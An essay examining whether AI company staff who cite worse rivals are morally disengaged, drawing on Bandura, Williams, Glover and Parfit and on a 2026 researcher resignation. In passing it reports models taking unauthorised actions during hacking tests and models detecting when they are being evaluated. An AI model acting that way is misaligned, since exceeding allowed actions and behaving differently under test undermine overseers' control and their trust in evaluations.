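On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

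In Bandura's terms, Coxon's complaint about OpenAI is closest to disregard of consequences, and his complaint about Anthropic describes advantageous comparison: Anthropic's staff see the danger, but their work looks acceptable beside what a rival would do. In most of Bandura's cases, people who face up to the harm find it harder to continue. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less often when they could see and hear the person they thought they were hurting. Facing up to the danger of AI can instead make it easier to continue, because a more dangerous technology makes a careless rival more frightening and a careful company look better.

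Coxon's account is more credible because he gave up a lot of money to give it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. But his evidence is limited because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI", and of China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

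The remark about paranoia matters most to the charge of disengagement, because Coxon is suggesting that his colleagues' beliefs about rivals are exaggerated in a way that lets them carry on with their work. But he hedges the remark heavily, and it is his impression of other people's states of mind.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two senior colleagues who publicly agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could but still lacked "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on its way to one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI could cause human extinction or something similarly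 bad, possibly within a few years. He added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Marks said he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

### Competition, China and having no choice

In Nolan's report, Marks said that companies keep building despite the danger because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This is probably right as an explanation of how companies behave. It becomes displacement of responsibility when someone inside a company treats the pressure as having made the decision for them.

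The appeal to China works the same way, except that a government supports it. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each trying to outpace Chinese AI companies, and that the Trump administration was keen to win that race. Bandura points out that authorities outside the laboratory rarely accept responsibility as openly as Milgram did. They encourage harmful conduct indirectly so that they can disown it if it goes wrong. If a government encourages the race without ordering anyone to build, it can say the company chose to, and the company can still deflect responsibility by saying it is serving the nation.

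Bandura also noticed that people hide their own part in an event by describing it as though no one had caused it. He quotes a driver who hit and demolished a telephone pole, then told the police that the pole was approaching and struck his car as he tried to swerve out of its way. People do something similar when they speak of AI as simply coming. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" and "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He does not say there who will hand over that power, and his own company is one of the few that could. But two sentences from a long essay are weak evidence, and in his later essays Amodei emphasizes the choices that builders make, which is the opposite of displacing responsibility.

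Outsiders can also partly check the claim to have no choice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking skills. Competition had therefore not made it impossible for them to pause. Yet OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Rivals limit the freedom of a company in this position, but it still has more choice than the word "inevitable" suggests.

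### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he regretted his life's work because people might misuse it. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

This is the no-difference argument alone, since Hinton did not claim that somebody else would have been worse or that anything had forced him. The closest of Bandura's mechanisms is diffusion of responsibility, but the fit is imperfect. In Bandura's examples, the other people take part, by sitting on the committee that sets the shocks or by shipping the weapons. Hinton's other people are the researchers who would have made the discoveries if he had not. Still, having many possible replacements can affect the conscience in much the same way as having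 many actual helpers, because it makes each person's own contribution seem almost negligible.

The remark is weak evidence that disengagement works. Hinton called the thought an excuse, and he still had regrets. If he had switched off his self-reproach completely, he would have had nothing to console himself for. He was also looking back on finished work, whereas engineers at a frontier AI company use the argument to decide whether to continue theirs. Hinton's word "normal" suggests that he expected people to recognise the excuse and thought it was common, though he didn't say how common.

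### Arms, cigarettes and guns

Bandura wanted his theory to cover ordinary business as well as massacres, and his 1999 paper examines three industries. None of the suppliers he quotes claims that someone worse would replace them. Their defences are cruder, which makes them useful for comparison.

The arms dealer Terpil, who excused his sales to Idi Amin by pointing to Dow Chemical, also avoided finding out what his customers did. "I don't ever want to know that," he told an interviewer. He said he would not have been in the business if he had thought about the consequences all the time, so "you have to blank it off". He traded as Intercontinental Technology and described himself as meeting "consumer needs".

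Cigarettes were killing more than 400,000 Americans a year when Bandura wrote, and he was struck by how many respectable people the tobacco trade relied on. Chemists found that ammonia made the body absorb nicotine faster. Biotechnologists engineered a tobacco plant with twice the nicotine, and film stars took large fees to smoke on screen. Legislators exempted nicotine from the drug laws after accepting campaign contributions from the industry. American trade officials threatened countries that tried to keep American cigarettes out. Bandura concluded that evil "requires a lot of good people doing a bit of it" while they remain indifferent to the suffering they cause together.

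The gun industry resembles AI more closely because it involves an escalation. When sales of low-calibre guns stagnated, manufacturers turned to faster-firing pistols with larger magazines. Police forces, afraid of being outgunned, replaced their revolvers with semi-automatics that used more lethal ammunition. A trade association executive compared the new models to new lines in fashion and argued that a gun with more stopping power was simply a more effective weapon. The industry also maintained that it made guns "not for the bad guys, but for the good guys" and could not help who got hold of them.

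A police officer who buys a better pistol because criminals have better pistols is making something like the worse-rival argument, and it may well be a good reason. The manufacturer cannot justify his sales the same way, because he helped to arm the criminals. An AI company that points to its rivals claims to be in the officer's position. Its critics think it is more like the manufacturer, because its own new models are part of what its rivals are hurrying to match.

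Bandura later extended the analysis to the entertainment industry and the wider corporate world in a book, *Moral Disengagement*. Dahl and Waltzer note in their critical review of it, *Moral Disengagement as a Psychological Construct*, that he also uses the book to argue about capital punishment, counter-terrorism and population growth. The remedies in his 1999 paper are mostly institutional. He thought societies could not rely on individual conscience to deter cruelty, so he wanted them to monitor harmful corporate practices, penalise and publicise them, and protect people who dissent. Such measures would make sense for AI companies even if people disagreed about the staff's motives.

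### Knowing the danger and carrying on

Anthropic's researchers do not behave like the people in the industries Bandura describes. Terpil avoided learning about the harm, and the tobacco companies disputed it for years. Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, told millions of people that their employer's product might kill everyone and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. Bandura also describes officials who arrange things so that bad news never reaches the top, but Marks says the people at the top of AI companies are the most worried.

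Some observers think this makes their conduct worse. The writer Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees of AI companies had made such claims before. The title of his essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents the admission as close to a threat. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction above 10% and keeps helping the company can't plead ignorance, and so needs an extraordinarily strong reason to continue. The usual reason is that someone else would be worse.

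Bandura's theory allows for moral disengagement in people who know they are causing harm, because a worthy cause can quiet their self-reproach. Soldiers, for example, know that they are killing people but may not blame themselves if they believe their cause is just.

Ana-Maria Stanciuc of the technology site The Next Web is more sympathetic, writing in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that the exchange exposes "not hypocrisy but a trap". Everyone involved appears to believe that the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon decided that this was not a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger decided that it was, and Stanciuc thinks he said so honestly instead of pretending that the problem was under control.

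The theory gives her some support. In Bandura's studies of adolescents, those who disengaged easily felt less guilt in advance about doing harm. People who are visibly troubled by their work and warn the public about it don't seem morally disengaged.

But someone can be troubled by a technology, even terrified of it, without feeling guilty or responsible for it, particularly if he thinks it would arrive without him. Coxon wrote that he had heard executives and senior researchers "express fear privately". Hubinger and Marks wrote about how dangerous AI is, but we can infer very little from that about whether either of them blames himself for working on it.

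A more cynical reading is that the warnings are advertising. Axios cites critics who say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours the largest companies. If the staff did not believe the warnings, they would have little need for moral disengagement. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt, and the accusation is hard to make against him because he lost his shares. Axios's reporters talked to dozens of people inside these companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". So the belief is probably sincere, at least among the researchers.

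Hubinger may not be the best test of the theory. He studies how to make AI safe, so he has a stronger reason to stay than Coxon, who worked on making models more powerful. Both men may have made the right choice. The harder cases are the people who share Hubinger's estimate of the danger and are training the next model.

Some technologists may have got used to the danger. Bandura thought that moral disengagement usually happens gradually, as people take small steps that trouble them less each time. The prison guard who strapped men's legs to the chair used to think about the executions when he got home, but "at last, it was just another job". Coxon told Mills that models' ability to detect when researchers are testing them was once an idea from science fiction but had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Surgeons and firefighters also get used to danger, though, and most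 people are glad that they do. Getting used to danger is a symptom of disengagement only if people also stop asking whether they should be causing it.

Coxon addressed the end of his post to the colleagues he was leaving. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) paraphrases him as asking whether they should put their heads down because it was happening anyway, or take the moment to call for different conditions. An employee could call for different conditions without resigning. The question is therefore awkward for anyone who uses the worse-rival argument, because even if the argument justifies staying at the company, it does not justify keeping quiet.

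### What developers tell researchers

Coxon's account is one man's impression, but social scientists have studied more systematically how AI developers talk about responsibility. For *Moral Engagement and Disengagement in Health Care AI Development*, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people who built predictive software for American health care. Some played down the possible harms or held other people responsible for preventing them, while others accepted that their own design decisions carried moral weight. The interviewees worried about problems such as inaccurate predictions for patients, and their products were far weaker than today's frontier models, so the study is best read as a record of an earlier period.

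In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 AI professionals, whom they found through the LinkedIn attendance lists of AI events. They held 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and spoke to 13 people both times. Half of the participants lived in the United States, and the most common occupations were manager, data scientist and researcher. The team chose the interview topics using computer analysis of newspaper articles and tweets. The interviews lasted between 30 and 92 minutes, and Anthis sorted the responses into themes.

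The interviewees found responsibility for harm one of the hardest things to think about. Simon, who sold customer-service software, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that "no one has full accountability or understanding of the whole process". His description closely matches Bandura's definition of diffusion of responsibility, although it may also be accurate about the software. Interviewees most often blamed the data. When asked about trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, they consistently said that the choice belonged to a person or institution other than themselves and their employer.

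One of them, Darius, came close to arguing that someone will build it anyway. He said in 2021 that he expected people to "keep pushing for the scale, whether that's good or bad", and added that it was not for him to judge. Others took responsibility themselves. Manish said that developers could not close their eyes and blame the data. When a government offered Erik's company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships, he blocked it and tried to convince the government that it was a very bad idea.

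*Method, Mind, and Morality* therefore gives good evidence that people who work on AI often place responsibility elsewhere, but almost none about the worse-rival argument. Most people recruited from LinkedIn events do not train frontier models, though at least one of the 44 participants worked at a leading laboratory. The last interviews took place in 2023, and the interviewers did not ask whether a less careful rival would take the participant's place.

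*Excuses, excuses* (*AI and Society*, 2025) draws on earlier studies of this kind and gives a more sympathetic explanation. It discusses "the problem of many hands", the philosophers' name for the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for what many people did together. The article concludes that developers do see themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions. But they lack a professional community that could scrutinize the ethics of their choices, and many of their workplaces make it hard to act on their conscience. If that is right, some of what looks like disengagement occurs because developers have nowhere to take their doubts.

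*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) deals more directly with competition. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to find out whether the people charged with ethical oversight could change or delay a product. He used the companies' published principles and safety frameworks, along with public statements, journalism and academic work. None of the companies had openly rejected ethics, and all four had visible ethics structures, but these often had only an advisory role when there was pressure to launch. Frimpong thinks oversight lost its influence because deadlines were short, its authority was weak and responsibilities were scattered across departments. He found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI.

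The study has serious limits, several of which Frimpong acknowledges. He worked alone, interviewed nobody and had no access to internal records. He also chose companies that were under heavy competitive pressure and had already been in public disputes over AI. He included no company that faced little competition, so he cannot show that competition caused the weakness. The study also leaves out Anthropic, which relies on the worse-rival argument more openly than any of the four companies he chose.

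If Frimpong is right about the pressure, his findings support people who say that competition constrains what a company can do. They also give executives a respectable new way to displace responsibility, which is to blame the structure. Bandura expected this difficulty and insisted that people are "producers as well as products of social systems". Here, the executives whom competition constrains also set the deadlines.

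None of this research shows how common the worse-rival argument is inside frontier AI companies, or how many of the people who use it feel relieved by it. The only evidence on these questions is reports from individuals such as Coxon and Zarkesh, who had both decided to leave.

### Reasons and rationalisations

The psychologists Dahl and Waltzer, both of the University of California, Santa Cruz, have a more basic objection to calling any of this moral disengagement. They argue that Bandura's theory mistakes ordinary moral reasoning for a failure of morality. He assumes that people who break one of their own principles without reproaching themselves must have switched the principle off. But principles conflict, and someone who lies to save a life may care a great deal about honesty and have decided that the life matters more.

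Dahl and Waltzer point to research with invented dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Children and adults often accept breaking a rule in such cases. They are weighing one principle against another rather than protecting their self-respect, since they themselves have done nothing wrong. Many also say they feel torn, which would be odd if people could simply turn a principle off.

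Psychologists' questionnaires for measuring moral disengagement leave little room for this. One version, for children and adolescents, counts agreeing that "It is alright to fight to protect your friends" as disengagement. In a 2006 study by Bandura and two colleagues, saying that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes counted as a sign of disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer give the D-Day landings as a counterexample. It is hard to believe that anyone approves of those landings to avoid losing self-respect.

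"It prevents more suffering than it causes" is a general form of the worse-rival argument. A similar questionnaire for technologists would classify everyone who accepts the argument as disengaged, whether their rivals were reckless or scrupulous. A high score could not be evidence against the argument, because agreeing with the argument would produce that score.

Dahl and Waltzer also think that Bandura's diagnoses depend on his own moral opinions. When a German minister welcomed a rise in the birth rate, Bandura wrote that she was lending legitimacy to a harmful practice, because he believed the world had too many people. Psychology cannot settle whether he was right about population. Dahl and Waltzer suggest "moral misengagement" as a more accurate term, because Bandura often means that people have applied their morals wrongly. Similarly, someone who calls Hubinger disengaged has usually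 already decided that he should not be working at Anthropic. That judgement may be correct, but it has to be defended with an argument about AI, which a theory of excuses does not provide.

Their last criticism is that many of Bandura's quotations come from tobacco executives and gun advocates who were defending themselves against lawsuits or public attack. People in that position seldom admit to doubts, so their statements are weak evidence of what they feel. Coxon makes a similar point about AI executives, writing that they choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and are more frightened in private. This is a reason to be careful about diagnosing moral disengagement in Amodei from his essays.

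Dahl and Waltzer propose instead that people are coping with conflict. They interviewed college students about cheating. Nearly all said that it was generally wrong, and every one of them could remember doing it. About half said they hadn't thought it was wrong at the time. Many of the rest mentioned a lack of time, the need for a good mark or the wish to help a friend. The two psychologists interpret these answers as signs of uncertainty and competing aims. But "I didn't have time to do it properly" also sounds like an excuse, and they accept that such memories need corroboration, so the interviews fit Bandura's theory about as well as theirs.

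Schaefer and Bouwmeester (2021) argue in *Reconceptualizing Moral Disengagement as a Process* that psychologists have confused disengagement in a particular decision with a person's general tendency to disengage. A questionnaire about that tendency cannot show what happened when a particular engineer decided to stay at a company.

A defender of Bandura can accept most of these criticisms and still keep the central idea. The questionnaires are crude, and people often have good reasons to break a rule. But two researchers can both believe that a rival company is reckless for different reasons. One has looked at how the rival tests its models and what it does when a test goes badly. The other needs to believe it because otherwise she would have to think about resigning. On this account, disengagement means holding a belief for the relief it brings, even if the belief is true. Bandura hints at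 this when he writes that a preference for violence biases people's estimates of the threat. Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" is a similar accusation.

This saves the theory but makes the charge of disengagement hard to prove or refute. If disengagement depends on why someone holds a belief, neither a questionnaire nor a post on X can establish it, and an honest researcher accused of it has no easy way to clear herself. The suspicion also applies to people who leave, because someone who has given up a fortune to resign has a strong motive to believe that the rivals were never so bad.

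Still, the two researchers would respond differently if the rival published its safety tests, let in outside inspectors and delayed a model that failed. The first would have to reconsider whether her own company was still needed, while the second would find a new justification, such as that the inspectors were not independent enough or that the real danger was China.

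## The case that a replacement does not excuse the person who acts

If the five premises of the worse-rival argument are all true, and an engineer believes them because she has studied the evidence, it would be hard to accuse her of moral disengagement. She might still be to blame for building the machine. Many people think we are responsible for our own acts in a way that we are not responsible for a rival's. If they are right, she can't excuse herself just by showing that a rival would have built it.

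### George and the older chemist

The standard example is George, a chemist whom the philosopher Bernard Williams invented for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his book with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. The job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along with greater zeal. The older chemist is helping George partly because that man's zeal alarms him.

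According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leads to the most happiness overall, so George should take the job. Williams objects both to this answer and to how obvious utilitarians find it. Under their theory, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. If George refuses, he is therefore responsible for any extra weapons the zealous chemist produces. Williams thinks this leaves out the ordinary idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

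His second example is harder. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free the others if Jim, as an honoured guest, shoots one of them himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams accepts that the deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but denies that Jim would have made them happen, because Pedro would do the killing. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", Williams says, he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase".

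Williams connects this with integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as a person, a cause, a career, or a hatred of cruelty or killing. A utilitarian has to treat his own commitments as one source of satisfaction among many, and give them up whenever other people's plans change which act has the best outcome. What George does with his life would then depend on the zealous chemist's ambitions. Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He gives no rule for telling such cases apart, though he suspects it matters that the people in front of Jim are real and present, while George's victims are hypothetical.

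George's case is a poor fit for most people who work on AI, because they aren't opposed to the technology. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases, and a safety researcher may feel that leaving the field would betray what she cares about most. An argument based on people's deepest commitments supports her staying as much as it supports George's refusal. The argument has much more force for an employee who thinks nobody should be building such systems yet, but keeps working on them because somebody worse would take over.

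Williams also admits that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict what the person can do. George apparently has only two options, but an experienced AI researcher usually has several others, so the claim that she has no better option needs more defence.

### Clean hands at other people's expense

The obvious objection is that George protects his integrity while other people suffer the consequences. If his colleague perfects a nerve agent two years sooner, George's integrity will not help the people it kills. Williams expects this charge, which he calls "self-indulgent squeamishness", and answers that it misdescribes what George feels. George's reluctance expresses his belief that taking the job would be wrong, and he does not experience it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary and other people's lives. Anyone who tells him to discount it is asking him to adopt the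 utilitarian view, which is the view in dispute.

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), is not satisfied with this answer. He calls the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover argues that people can overrule some of their moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by an experiment on an animal may think about what medical research achieves and decide that his first reaction was exaggerated. Moral feelings are also hard to tell from habit, as when an atheist who went to church as a child feels guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday morning.

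Glover's last doubt is about the difference between doing and allowing. If Jim had to choose between shooting one man and letting Pedro shoot him, the Solzhenitsyn principle would seem to imply that it is worse for Jim to shoot, though the man dies either way. Glover is sceptical of the usual arguments for this view. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away and shouts that it is her onion, and it breaks.

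This is a good criticism of a man who refuses *in order to* preserve his integrity. But someone who won't make nerve gas may be thinking only of the people it would kill. Glover partly allows for this. He says that if Jim told us he just couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see an admirable trait that was too strong in him. But if Jim said he had concluded from an article by Bernard Williams that his integrity was worth nineteen lives, he would deserve the criticism.

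### What Glover accepts

Glover defends consequentialism, the view that only results matter in judging an act, but he doesn't readily excuse the weapons scientist. He starts with the worry that "if I don't do it, someone else will" could excuse almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or as chief torturer for the South African police. People used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa. He then distinguishes the claim that an act makes hardly any difference from the claim that it makes none.

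Glover rejects most versions of the first claim. Some rest on an illusion of scale. Saving one person from a famine looks trivial compared with the whole famine, but not compared with any other act that saves a life. Others ignore the way small harms add up. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit steals and eats one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. They leave with a clear conscience because no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together they have again eaten all the lunches.

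Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Here each has taken one-hundredth of a hundred lunches, or one whole lunch, as before. The same calculation applies to a large company. If a thousand people together bring forward a dangerous AI system by a year, each has brought it forward by nearly nine hours on average.

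The principle doesn't apply where the outcome depends on a sharp threshold that the act fails to cross, as when someone casts one more vote for a candidate who wins by thousands. It also doesn't deal with replacements. If another bandit were waiting to take the place of anyone who stayed at home, the villagers would lose their lunches whatever any one bandit decided. This is the strict form of the no-difference argument, and Glover finds it much harder to refute. He doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, because a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else would otherwise do it.

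Glover thinks the argument often fails because taking the job has other effects. The scientist could have done useful research elsewhere, whereas the other applicant might not care whether his work was useful. Accepting the job also makes weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it slightly less so. A scientist who refuses can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal sometimes encourages another, an effect Glover calls a spiral.

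Glover also considers a scientist who accepts the job but plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired. This plan makes the most of George's being less zealous than his rival. Glover warns that it would require constant deceit, which might spread to the rest of his life, and that he might come to despise himself. A careful AI company instead hopes to reduce the danger by doing the work well and staying near the front of the field, which spares its employees the deceit but contributes more to the technology.

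Where these effects are too weak, Glover accepts the no-difference argument. His example is an obscure scientist, much like George, with a large family and little chance of any other job. Leading AI researchers are seldom in that position, because they are in demand and colleagues and journalists notice when they resign. So even if only results matter, many of them would need a better argument than that someone else would do the work. They may have one if, as Amodei claims, a careful company also makes its rivals more careful, since that side effect would favour taking part.

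Glover concludes that when the no-difference argument is sound, it may sometimes be better not to say so publicly. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains the worry that people would use specious versions of the argument to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Leaders of AI companies have instead made their version famous. Even if it is sound for the most careful of them, the others can repeat it whether or not it is sound for them.

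### Harm that several people do together

Derek Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to judge acts one at a time, as Glover does. He imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

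Parfit applies the idea to a thousand torturers. At first, each had his own victim and turned a switch a thousand times, adding a little pain each time. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as before. He would presumably also reject an engineer's excuse that she had written only a small part of the code.

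Small risks count in a similar way. Parfit says a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. In a world of eight billion, someone who raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million adds 8,000 expected deaths. A safety researcher who lowers it by the same amount prevents 8,000 expected deaths, so this reasoning doesn't favour leaving over staying.

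Parfit's principle doesn't fit George's case very well, because X and Y both fire, whereas the zealous chemist hasn't done anything yet. It fits AI companies better, since their rivals are already building. Two more of Parfit's cases bear on the remaining question of whether the principle condemns a company whose rival would do worse.

In the first case, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. Y's act is not worse for the man, because it spares him a painful death. Parfit still says that Y acts wrongly, because X and Y together harm him. In the second case, X has again poisoned the man, and Y knows it. Y can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit says that Y ought to do it, and he calls X "the real murderer".

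Y's act has the same effect on the victim in both cases, but the cases differ in what would have happened without X. Parfit defines the people who together do a harm as the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. In the second case this group is X alone, because Y would never have killed a healthy man. In the first, Y would have killed the victim even if X had done nothing.

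Parfit's distinction can be extended to technology companies with worse rivals. If a careful company builds only because a reckless one is building, and thereby makes a catastrophe less likely, it resembles the Y who saves a life. If it would have built the same system without a rival, it shares responsibility for the danger even if its version is safer. Two companies that each build only because of the other can't both claim to be innocent, since either could have ended the danger by stopping.

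Given his hopes for medicine, Amodei would probably want somebody to build powerful AI even without competition from OpenAI or China, though he might want it to happen much more slowly. If so, Anthropic can blame its rivals for the risks of hurrying, but not for the risks it would have taken at its own pace.

### Complicity

Philosophers call contributing to someone else's wrong complicity, but they disagree about how much involvement it takes. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin report in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz emphasises participatory intention, which means intending to do one's part towards an end that a group shares. An engineer on a team that trains a dangerous model intends to do her part in training it, whether or not another applicant would have taken her job.

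Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin, a philosopher, require less for complicity. They hold that a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or ought to know, that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. She need not share the wrongdoer's aims. A person can contribute to a crime without joining it, just as someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

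People who commit a wrong jointly bear more responsibility for it than accomplices do. In their précis of the book (2017), Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals, each of whom bears full responsibility for the result. So if it is wrong to train a certain model, a company that trains it commits a wrong itself and is not merely complicit in its rivals' wrong. The engineers who train the model together are plausibly co-principals. Complicity better describes the investors, the chip suppliers and perhaps some employees who work on other products.

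Complicity also comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin measure it partly by how essential, central, close and irreversible the contribution was, according to a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013). Replaceability mainly affects how essential it was. If a dozen suppliers could have provided the chips, the one that did was less essential to the result. But it still knew what the chips were for and delivered them, so having eleven possible replacements makes it less complicit but doesn't fully excuse it.

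People who act under pressure can still be complicit. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their categories, describes an engineer who helps to build an oppressive system because she will otherwise lose her job. It classes her as a complicit collaborator, along with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, though the threat relieves the teller of blame.

Lepora and Goodin don't think complicity is always the wrong choice. In the book's introduction, Lepora recalls a soldier in a war-torn country who asked her whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes, because if he was going to do it anyway, it was better that his victim not also suffer an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. But she wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. Lepora and Goodin later discuss aid organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps through the militias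 responsible for the genocide, and Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews.

They think such a contribution is wrong as far as it goes, even when it is the best thing to do on balance. They also think we do people in this position a grievous injustice if we deny either that those people contributed to a wrong or that they may have been right to do so.

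A builder who makes the worse-rival argument can therefore be right about the risks and still have what Lepora and Goodin call "a case to answer". The builder owes other people an account of what the alternatives were and why this one was best. According to the review, Lepora and Goodin hope that people who recognise their complicity early will avoid long denial and the habit of continuing down a damaging path. It also seems reasonable to expect a builder who uses a bad situation as a justification to keep checking whether it is still so bad, and to help improve it, as So8res demands of anyone who joins the race.

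Some people will find this too demanding, since it asks a person who did the best thing available to admit to a wrong. Others will think it too easy, because a company could publish a statement of regret every year and still build what it would have built anyway. The requirement to account for oneself has a practical effect only if someone else can judge the account and act on it.

### Justified, blameless or neither

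Philosophers distinguish a justification, which shows that an act was right, from an excuse, which accepts that the act was wrong but shows that the person was not to blame. The bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has at least an excuse. People who make the worse-rival argument are offering a justification, because they claim that building the technology is right. "Everyone is doing it and I'm only one engineer" sounds more like an excuse, and a weak one, since nobody forced the engineer to apply for the job.

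Whether a choice is justified is a separate question from whether the person deserves credit or blame for it. Suppose an engineer joins a careful company purely for the money, without considering whether its rivals are worse. If they are, her choice may be justified, but she deserves no credit for it and perhaps some blame for not asking. Another engineer investigates the rivals thoroughly and concludes that they are reckless, but is mistaken through no fault of her own. Her choice to join may have been wrong, but we wouldn't blame her for it. Zarkesh takes roughly this view of Anthropic's founders, whose judgement seemed sincere and far from foolish at the time.

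Glover warns against confusing these questions in the other direction. Because we admire people who refuse to take part in something terrible, we easily conclude that refusing was right. A researcher who gives up a fortune to leave an AI company has shown courage, but it doesn't follow that the world is safer without her there, or that colleagues who stayed have shown less courage.

Blame also depends on how people got into their position. Williams notes that examples such as Jim's begin with the situation already under way, so we never ask what the person did to bring it about. Jim came across the firing squad by accident. If he had sold the captain the rifles, we would think differently of him, even if he should still shoot one man to save nineteen.

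### A rule against building it

In 2026 Mowshowitz made the objection more bluntly than any of these philosophers. His reply to Alexander opens by suggesting that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should maybe stop, and ideally tell everybody else to stop too. He calls this the obvious, "first-level" thing to do, and says anyone who carries on needs "a damn good reason".

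This could mean that building such a thing is forbidden whatever the consequences, as his phrase "deontologically evil" suggests. Or the rule could be a presumption that a good enough reason can overcome, and the worse-rival argument might be such a reason. The second reading is probably better, since Mowshowitz isn't a deontologist. His case also doesn't depend entirely on the rule. Alexander had named four assumptions that would support a policy of stopping and raising the alarm, one of which was that racing is deontologically evil. Mowshowitz answers that the policy might be a good idea even if all four were false.

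Even as a presumption, Mowshowitz's rule changes the argument. On a calculation of risks alone, a careful builder should take part if that makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely. Under Mowshowitz's rule, he would have to show good evidence of a large reduction in risk. A slight reduction would not be enough, particularly when he has estimated it himself and stands to become rich.

Glover doubted that anyone could defend an absolute prohibition. He argued that people who stop appealing to consequences can rely only on intuition or authority, and that a long list of forbidden acts may leave someone with no permissible option. "Don't build something that might kill everyone" is at least a short rule with unusually wide appeal, but it is hard to say how large a chance counts as "might". A one-in-a-billion chance surely shouldn't stop a useful project, but Hubinger's estimate of more than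 10% within a decade would count under almost any definition.

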